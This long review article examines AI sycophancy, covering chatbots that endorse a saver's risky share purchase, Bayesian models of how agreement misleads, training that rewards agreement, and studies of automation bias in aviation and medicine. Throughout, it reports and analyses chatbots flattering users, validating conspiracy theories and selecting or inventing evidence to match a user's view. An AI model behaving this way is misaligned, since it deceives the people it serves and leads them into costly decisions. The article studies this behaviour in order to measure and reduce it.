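# Agreeable AI advice and the harm done when people act on it

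## From agreeable answer to harmful act: the steps and the terms

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts warrant. Most research on it concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce fluent answers. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most of those papers deal with what the model writes. Far fewer studies follow users afterwards to see whether the agreement changed a decision and whether anyone was worse off as a result.

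In an ordinary case, a person has saved for the deposit on a house and hopes to buy in two years. They believe in one company, plan to put most of the savings into its shares, and ask a chatbot whether the plan is sound. The plan is unsound for this saver because a single company's shares can lose half their value in a year, and two years leave little time for a recovery. But the chatbot replies that the plan is bold and well reasoned.

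### The chain and where it can break

Several steps separate that exchange from a lost deposit. The saver holds a view and the chatbot agrees with it. The saver then either changes their belief or becomes surer of the one they had. They decide to buy, or to buy more, and then place the order. The consequence comes when the price falls and the saver can no longer afford the house.

Any of these links can fail. The chatbot may object to the plan. The saver may discount the praise, knowing that chatbots praise most plans, or may already have decided so firmly that the answer has no effect. In that last case the loss still happens, but the agreement did not cause it. A study of harm therefore needs a no-advice control, a comparison group that makes the same decisions without consulting the AI. The saver may also decide to go ahead but never act, because a partner objects or the saver never finishes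 the form. Or the saver may act and lose nothing because the shares rise.

There is evidence that agreeable answers do not always push people further towards the choice they already favoured. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who chatted with an AI before a decision with people who decided alone. The chatbot's arguments favoured whatever each participant was already inclined to do, yet participants with opposite inclinations ended up closer together than those who had no chat. An answer that supports someone's plan can still include information that changes their mind.

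There is also evidence that agreeable answers sometimes lead to harmful acts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They could mostly measure only the potential for harm, since a transcript often does not show what the user did next. In some conversations, though, users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude validated and had acted on them. Other users had sent messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it.

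### Terms for the person's side

A decision aid is any system that gives information, warnings or recommendations to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include the saver's chatbot, a cockpit warning system and the software that checks a doctor's prescriptions. Most of the terms for the mistakes people make when using decision aids come from research on older systems like the last two.

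Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the aid's cue becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to commission errors, in which people do something wrong because the aid advised it, and omission errors, in which they fail to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it.

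*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error with prescribing software. Participants acted on false alerts, and when the software gave no alert for a dangerous prescription, they missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software. The saver commits the first kind of error by buying because the chatbot endorsed the purchase. The saver would commit the second kind if the chatbot answered a question about dealing fees without mentioning the risk, and the saver therefore never looked into it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission errors more narrowly, limiting the term to cases where clinicians already have information that contradicts the advice. The wider definition suits the saver better, because the saver may have no such information.

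Overreliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. A saver who reads widely and weighs the evidence but still accepts a bad answer has overrelied on it without automation bias, because they did not skip the work. Uptake is the share of people who carry out the advice or encouragement they receive, and high uptake is good when the advice is good.

An action error occurs when a person acts wrongly, or wrongly fails to act, after consulting the aid. Whether this is wrong depends on what the person could have known at the time, so the saver has made an action error even if the company's shares happen to double. Action errors and damage therefore need to be counted separately.

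### What sycophancy is not

The definition of sycophancy describes the answer and leaves its effects open. An earlier version of a California bill on companion chatbots, in a California Assembly document, instead defined "excessively sycophantic" by the likelihood of impairing the user's autonomy. Under that definition, nobody can ask whether excessive sycophancy affects decisions, because the effect is part of the term's meaning. The law that California enacted in September 2026 omits the term from its definitions. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it requires operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" when the user is a child. This rule concerns behaviour, which an auditor can check in a transcript.

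Plain inaccuracy is a wrong answer that does not depend on the user's view. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) contrast sycophancy with hallucination, in which a model invents falsehoods. They suggest that a chatbot is likely to say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same distinction in their formal measure, which counts agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys and excludes errors that arise even when the message conveys no false belief.

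This suggests a test for the savings case. A tester could describe the plan to the chatbot once in neutral words, once as the saver's own cherished idea, and once as a brother's idea that the saver thinks foolish. If the chatbot approves all three times, the fault is a lack of knowledge about risk. If its answer changes to match the opinion in the message, it is sycophantic. The saver could lose the same money either way, but the developer would have a different fault to fix.

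Persuasion moves the user to a new view. If the saver had arrived planning to open a deposit account and left planning to buy shares, the chatbot would have persuaded them. Sycophancy strengthens a view the user already holds. The saver favoured the shares before and after the chat, but now plans to invest more in them. A study that records only which option people favour before and after a chat can therefore miss the effect entirely.

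Warmth is a matter of tone. A chatbot can tell the saver that the hope of a house is a good one, that the worry about missing out is understandable, and that deposit money does not belong in one share. Praise is also separate from agreement, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can do either without the other, or both. The definition of sycophancy includes flattery, so it covers unwarranted praise, but it does not cover a friendly manner. Experimenters can hold tone fixed, as in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), where all versions of the chatbot had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to participants' views. In training, however, warmth and agreement are hard to separate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth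 made wrong answers more likely, with a larger increase when the user's message stated a belief.

### Hard cases

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a borderline answer counts as sycophantic only if three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces the answer's accuracy, scrutiny or completeness, for instance by leaving out a caveat that ought to be there. When three annotators applied the rule to 48 items, their final verdicts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This suggests the rule is usable, though careful people will still apply it differently.

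Suppose first that the user is right. The saver proposes to keep the deposit in an insured account, and the chatbot approves. The facts warrant the approval, so the answer is not sycophantic; *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls this genuine agreement. But a chatbot that would have approved any plan is right only by accident. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model's change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because an unsupported claim can happen to be true. One correct endorsement does the saver no harm, but it is no evidence that the next one will be sound. Only repeating the question with the user's view changed can show that.

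Matters of taste are less clear. If the saver would rather risk the deposit than regret missing out, the chatbot has no fact to contradict them with, and accepting the preference is not sycophancy. The size of the risk is still a factual question. An answer that defers to the preference and lists only the reasons for buying fails the rule of Li and colleagues, who count missing alternatives as a loss. Many experts would agree. Ye and colleagues' respondents used a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). On average, they gave 1.11 to a model that reflects the user's reading of a subjective matter without presenting other viewpoints, and 1.74 to unwarranted praise.

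The most contested case is a reply that doesn't comment on the user's plan. The saver mentions the house, announces the plan and asks only how to place the order cheaply, and the chatbot explains only the fees. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, hold that such a seemingly neutral reply can act as implicit affirmation, though they exclude it from their main measure to keep the estimates conservative. Experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues gave near-neutral ratings, 0.14 on average, to a group of behaviours that includes withholding feedback to spare the user's feelings. The group also includes milder behaviours, such as mirroring the user's style, so the average doesn't show how the experts rated withholding feedback on its own.

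The chatbot's silence about the risk reflects missing information if the saver never mentioned the house. The silence is sycophantic if the saver did mention the house and the same chatbot would have raised the risk with someone who sounded doubtful. In both cases, a saver who fails to notice the risk because of the silence makes an omission error.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval. Raters compare two answers to the same message, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer raters prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted score. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Shapira and colleagues show how training can amplify this preference. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each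 answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the chatbot would at first endorse the saver's plan three times in ten, and endorsements score one point more than corrections. With β = 1, endorsement rises to about 54%. If corrections score one point more instead, it falls to about 14%. When the same researchers tested public reward models on messages that contained a user's mistaken belief, agreeing answers scored higher on average than correcting ones for roughly 30–40% of the messages. For the rest, correcting answers scored at least as high on average.

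Users seem to approve of agreement, up to a point. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that it described as overly flattering or agreeable. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people judged a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when its instructions made it more sycophantic than usual. User approval is also not the only cause of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues attached false claims to factual questions in their experiments on in-context updating. Models accepted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling them that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they accepted the user's claim. Some apparent sycophancy may therefore come from giving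 too much weight to whatever the message contains.

### The claim in six premises

The claim that agreeable AI advice does serious harm, and that the usual tests miss this harm, depends on six premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. AI systems agree too often with people who are wrong. The chatbot endorses the saver's plan when the facts call for a warning.
2. People take the agreement as evidence. The saver becomes surer of the plan because the chatbot endorsed it.
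3. Their decisions change. The saver commits money that they would otherwise have kept back.
4. They act. The order goes through.
5. The acts do damage. Across many such savers, the losses exceed what the same people would have lost without the chatbot.
6. Tests of answers alone do not reveal how much. An answer-content test, which grades only the text a model produces, can record that the chatbot endorsed the plan. It cannot count the savers who bought, or separate them from those who would have bought anyway.

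## What an adviser's agreement is worth as evidence

The chatbot's endorsement of the saver's plan is evidence that the plan is good only if the chatbot endorses good plans more often than bad ones. A saver who knows that the chatbot endorses every plan can predict its answer before asking, so the answer should not change the saver's confidence in the plan.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Call the user's chance of being right before asking r. Call the adviser's chance of agreeing a if the user is right and b if the user is wrong. Once the adviser has agreed, the user's chance of being right is

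ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

An adviser's agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by a/b, where a is the probability that the adviser agrees with a user who is right and b is the probability that it agrees with one who is wrong. If a and b are equal, the odds don't change. An adviser that agrees with 80% of right users and 80% of wrong ones is therefore as uninformative as one that always agrees, even though it sometimes objects.

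### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 users each face a choice between two options, and 700 of them favour the right one. An independent adviser, who doesn't know which option the user favours, picks the right one 85% of the time. It agrees with 595 of the 700 users who are right. It also agrees with 45 of the 300 who are wrong, because there is only one wrong option to pick when it errs. Of the 640 users who hear agreement, 595 are right, so agreement raises a user's chance of being right from 70% to about 93%.

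A sycophantic adviser agrees with 95% of right users and 60% of wrong ones. Of the 845 users it agrees with, 665 are right and 180 are wrong, so its agreement raises the chance that a user is right only from 70% to about 79%. The 180 wrong users receive false confirmation, which means the adviser agrees with an initial judgement that is wrong.

| Per 1,000 users | Independent adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
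|---|---|---|
| Right users who hear agreement (of 700) | 595 | 665 |
| Wrong users who hear agreement (of 300) | 45 | 180 |
| Chance of being right after agreement | 93% | 79% |
| Chance of being right after disagreement | 29% | 23% |

An objection from the sycophantic adviser gives a user more reason to reconsider than one from the independent adviser, because the sycophantic adviser objects to only 5% of users who are right. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) follows a 1985 model by Calvert in arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased foreign policy adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Human advisers may also have a motive to agree. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a superior's opinion when their firm evaluates their performance subjectively.

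The 93% figure assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the user's. If the same misleading news story has fooled both, b is higher than 15% and agreement is weaker evidence, even if the adviser is not sycophantic. The same problem arises when a user asks a second chatbot to confirm the first. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labelled the difficulties that students showed in mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human experts' consensus labels, and a majority vote matched those labels no better than the best single model did. The models shared many of their errors, so the second and third opinions added little.

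### The threshold for acting

A 79% chance of being right is enough for some decisions and too low for others. Let G be what the user gains by acting if right, let L be what the user loses by acting if wrong, and suppose that holding back costs nothing. If the chance of being right is p, acting brings pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

p > L/(L + G).

Pauker and Kassirer devised the rule for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with G and H with L gives the formula above. The rule applies when no further test is available, so a user who can easily check should usually do that first. It describes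 what people ought to do, and Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds are often very different.

Suppose the loss is five times the gain (L = 5, G = 1). The threshold is then 5/6, or about 83%, so a user with a 70% chance of being right holds back without advice. If the user mistakes the sycophantic adviser for an independent one, its agreement raises their estimate to 93% and they act, although the true chance is 79%. Of the 845 users who act, 665 gain 1 each and 180 lose 5 each, for a net loss of 235, or about 0.28 per user who acts. If the adviser had been independent, 640 users would have acted, for a net gain of 370.

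The mistake does damage only when the possible loss is between about 3.7 and 13 times the possible gain. Acting is worthwhile when the odds of being right exceed the ratio of loss to gain, L/G. After sycophantic agreement, the true odds are 665 to 180, or about 3.7 to 1, but the user believes they are 595 to 45, or about 13 to 1. If L/G is below 3.7, acting is worthwhile despite the mistake, and if it is above about 13, even the misled user holds back. Between these ratios, the user acts because they wrongly think the evidence is good enough to justify the risk.

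The adviser's effect also depends on what the users would have done alone. If all 1,000 had acted at these stakes with a 70% chance of being right, they would have lost 800 in total. If they had instead consulted the sycophantic adviser and dropped their plans whenever it objected, 120 wrong users and 35 right ones would have stopped, and the total loss would have been 235. An adviser with a strong bias towards agreement can therefore still leave rash users better off than if they had asked nobody.

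### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

So far the adviser has only given a verdict, but chatbots also supply examples and reasons. Batista and Griffiths analyse what happens when the user's own belief determines which ones appear. In their model, a user has seen some data and gives each possible explanation a probability. The user picks one explanation, choosing likelier ones more often, and tells it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores this guess and returns an example from the real world. Over many rounds, the user's belief settles on the truth, provided the truth is among the explanations the user considers.

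A sycophantic chatbot responds to a user's guess with an example of what the world would produce if the guess were correct. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly, and their only mistake is to treat the example as independent evidence when it was based on the guess. This can mislead even a user who has no wish to be right and no habit of favouring confirming evidence.

Batista and Griffiths prove that users' average belief then does not change. For example, suppose there are two explanations, A and B, and 1,000 users each give A a probability of 60%. A certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 40% of the time if B is true. About 600 users propose A to the chatbot, and 480 of them receive this kind of example. The other 400 propose B, and 160 of them receive it. Each of the 640 recipients correctly calculates that the example raises the probability of A to 75%. The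 remaining 360 users receive the other kind of example and lower the probability of A to 33%. The average probability is still 60%.

That calculation is the same whether A or B is true. The examples reflect what users guessed, and users guessed in proportion to what they already believed. If the exchange goes on for many rounds, about 600 users become almost certain of A and about 400 almost certain of B. Each user grows much surer without the group learning anything about which is true. The average belief does not change, so a survey that tracked only the average would find no effect.

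To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people an adapted version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Most people's guesses in puzzles like this are too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that was supposed to fit the true rule.

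The five groups differed in the chatbot's instructions. In one, it chose sequences at random from a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed, and 29.5% of participants found the rule. That share was 14.1% when the chatbot chose sequences that contradicted the guess and 8.4% when it chose sequences that fitted the guess. With the default chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose, only 5.9% found the rule. Average confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random group but rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot.

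In the fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but did not tell it how to choose sequences. In this group 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate with the default chatbot. With roughly 100 people in each group, the difference is about six people and may be due to chance. Still, the group with the most flattering chatbot did not do worst, which fits the theory, because in the theory praise matters only if it changes which examples the user sees.

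The experiment has several limitations. Dropout was uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. People who had just watched their guess fail may have been more likely to leave, but dropout probably doesn't explain the main gap in discovery rates. Even if 16.1% of the random group had left before giving a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%. The gap between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it was not statistically significant, so the advantage of the random list may come partly from its variety. No group worked without a chatbot, so although the default chatbot did much worse than a good source of examples, the experiment can't show that it left people worse off than working alone.

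### Agreement over many rounds

A single endorsement moved the user in the worked example by nine points. A long conversation can move a user further, because their growing confidence shapes what they say next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this feedback. The simulated user starts at 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user voices an opinion, chosen with a probability that matches their current belief. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one.

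The chatbot gives a sycophantic report with some fixed probability, and otherwise picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic report is whichever claim most supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot must invent it. The user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

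Each report multiplies or divides the trusting user's odds by 1.5, so twelve more misleading reports than correct ones are enough to push the user past 99% confidence in the false claim. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot, but it happened significantly more often when only one report in ten was sycophantic. When every report was sycophantic, it happened in half of all conversations. In that case the user's first stated opinion determines which way the conversation goes, and the other half of users become certain of the truth for equally bad reasons.

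The ideal user in these runs reasons perfectly, but from the false belief that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and tries to infer from the conversation how often it behaves that way. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an honest chatbot when between 10% and 50% of reports were sycophantic. At higher rates, the user noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the reports.

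Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. With the informed user, this selective chatbot caused more false certainty than the one that invented evidence. The researchers suggest that selection is harder for the user to detect.

These remaining effects are small. Under correct Bayesian updating, a user who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the chatbot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are slight, but argue that even these matter when a billion people use chatbots. The effects come from simulations, and the researchers chose the numbers for plausibility. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some support for the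 feedback. It fitted statistical models to real chat logs containing delusional beliefs, and a model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The better fit doesn't prove causation, and people in such logs are not typical users.

### What it takes to discount agreement

The main objection to all these models is that people know chatbots are agreeable and can allow for it, as the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests many do. In the worked example, a user who knows that the adviser agrees with 95% of right users and 60% of wrong ones correctly calculates a 79% chance of being right, which is below the 83% threshold, and doesn't act. This avoids the loss of 235. But the user also misses the gain of 370 that an independent adviser would have made possible, because discounting the agreement corrects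 for the adviser's bias without supplying the information an independent adviser would have given.

Numerical advice is easier to correct than a yes or no. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the adviser has an imperfect estimate of the best choice and shifts its report towards what the user already favours. If the user knows the average shift, they can subtract it to get an unbiased estimate. Two users with opposite leanings then both move towards the same answer on average. The advice pushes them apart only if the shift is larger than they expected. If the size of the shift varies unpredictably, the report is less precise and deserves less weight, but still has some value.

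To discount an adviser's agreement correctly, a user needs to know how often the adviser endorses wrong views. A moderate error about this rate can undo the protection that discounting gives. In the example, a user who believes the adviser endorses 40% of wrong users, when the true rate is 60%, puts their own chance of being right at 85% and acts. Users also need to know how reliable their own judgement is. A user who knows both of the adviser's rates but thinks their own views are right 76% of the time, instead of 70%, also ends up just above the threshold for acting.

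Users can't tell how much an adviser's agreement is worth from its overall agreement rate alone. The adviser in the example agrees with 84.5% of users. If it agreed equally often with right and wrong users, a user it agreed with would still have a 70% chance of being right. If it never objected to a right user, that chance would be nearly 83%. To find out where the actual chance falls in that range, the user has to learn afterwards which of the endorsed views were wrong, and someone buying a house may have only one such decision to learn from.

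The rates also change with the question. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which phrasing the same input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic the answers were. It also cites tests by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed 46% of their classifications on average when asked only "are you sure?" Agreement is therefore weaker evidence when it follows pushback from the user than when it comes in the first reply. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often on questions they had originally answered wrongly. If that holds generally, agreement is least reliable on the subjects where the chatbot is least accurate, and users often can't tell which those are.

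Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, offer a theoretical reason to expect differences between topics. They model a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. A highly reliable assistant would often give bold answers, so if users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating the assistant's answers. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what the user already believes, where users are less likely to check them. The size of that shift depends partly on how good the assistant really is on the topic, so users may need to discount its agreement by different amounts on tax and medical questions.

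People who are generally suspicious of flattery may also fail to discount an adviser's agreement. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe during weeks of conversation with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. The transcripts show that he came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. A user can avoid part of the problem by asking the question without revealing which answer they prefer, because the chatbot then has no stated view to agree with. This won't work for the saver who has spent half an hour describing the house, because the description has already revealed the preferred answer.

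## Automation bias: accepting advice that is wrong

People often follow a decision aid that is wrong, even when they have been warned that it makes mistakes and are able to check it. Most of the evidence is older than chatbots and comes from aviation. By the 1990s, cockpit computers calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults, and researchers wanted to know what crews did when the computers were wrong.

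### Experiments in aviation

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing a route in mid-flight. One version let the pilots sketch their own routes, while another proposed a route automatically. When the proposed route was poor, pilots who saw it explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to choose a poor route than pilots who had to sketch their own.

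Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) tested pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes missed an event or gave a false indication. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected cues that never appeared, so asking people afterwards is a poor way to find out whether they checked.

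*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond, and the other half, the control group, got no advice. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

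Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students with the aid followed most of the wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought it was right about 82% of the time when it gave an instruction, but the true figure was 94%.

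| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid still improved the total score, because its help on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the damage on the other 12. If students had behaved the same way however reliable the aid was, it would have stopped improving the score once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats all events as equally important, which they rarely are outside a laboratory.

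The form of the advice matters too. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, studied how pilots handle ice on an aircraft, which requires different responses on the wing and the tail. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display improved how pilots handled the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than the pilots with no aid, and the harm was greater with the command display.

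A pilot with a status display still has to choose the response, which gives them a chance to notice that something doesn't fit. A command removes that step. The saver with the house deposit likewise has to reach their own conclusion if a chatbot only describes how far single shares can fall, but not if it tells them to go ahead.

### Attention and workload

The best-known explanation of these errors is in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). When people have several tasks to do at once and an aid seems to be handling one of them well, they shift attention from that task to the others. This is often sensible, but it means their attention is elsewhere when the aid fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

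People can look at information without paying attention to it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. A safeguard that only makes users open the evidence, such as a link they must click, may therefore do little to stop them from following wrong advice.

### Clinicians and faulty decision support

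Medical researchers have studied automation bias in clinicians using software that interprets heart traces or warns about drugs. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed this work in 2012 and proposed measuring the bias by counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician abandons a correct answer for the software's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 6% to 11% in the reviewed studies and cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. These older systems mostly gave short answers to narrow questions, whereas a chatbot can also argue for its answer.

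The 2017 prescribing experiment found much larger effects. Its 120 medical students each worked through nine cases, and each case included one drug that was dangerous for the patient. Students missed the danger in 49% of cases without software, in 8% with software that worked and in 78% with software that failed to warn them. The faulty software also gave a false alert about a safe drug in each case. Students then left out the safe drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% when they had no software. They could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen and were instructed always to check it.

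The study's design may exaggerate the omission errors, because every faulty case combined a missed danger with a false alert. Some students may have taken the false alert for the only problem and stopped looking. The students also had less experience than the doctors who usually use such systems.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 practising radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and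 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These large falls don't measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions alone, because part of each fall is the loss of the help that correct suggestions gave. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that clinical systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

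### Results from 2026

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (about 7%), a participant replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI's estimate led a participant to correct a wrong answer.

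More of these reversals were therefore harmful than helpful, although the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, for example, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. An aid can reduce the average error and still move some estimates to the wrong side of the threshold for a decision.

The 7% figure could understate or overstate how easily the AI misled people. It is a share of all aided judgements, including many where the AI was right or the participant had started out wrong, so the rate among participants who started out right and then received wrong advice must be higher. But the AI may not have caused all of these changes, because experts sometimes change a difficult estimate when they repeat it after two weeks. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

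*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians, the medical experiment most like consulting a chatbot. The physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and put clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the cases. The group given the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who read the faulty advice.

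The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled by a fluent wrong answer they chose to look up. It did not test whether the training helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that every group took the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Two mammography studies from 2026 examine different AI errors, wrong recommendations in the first and missing ones in the second. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports on the first, led by Filippo Pesapane and published in *European Radiology*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

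Radiologists followed a shifted recommendation in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making a judgement. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct first reading to match it in 33.9% of cases. Judging first therefore gave them little protection. The study was small and half of its cases were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in a clinic.

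The second study, by Yan Chen and colleagues in *Radiology*, used a commercial AI product and the mistakes it actually made. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. In the 14 cancer cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. In the 14 cases where the AI wrongly marked something suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with the AI, up from 21% without it.

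The readers seem to have checked the AI's marks for themselves but treated an unmarked image as a sign that nothing was wrong. A general reluctance to call women back in the second round would produce the same two changes. But eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the cancers the AI had missed, which suggests the readers searched those images less thoroughly.

### What raises and lowers the bias

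Experience usually reduces automation bias, though by different amounts in different studies. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists followed shifted recommendations in 41.7% of cases when they saw the recommendation first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a larger difference among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI gave false findings, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable with or without the AI.

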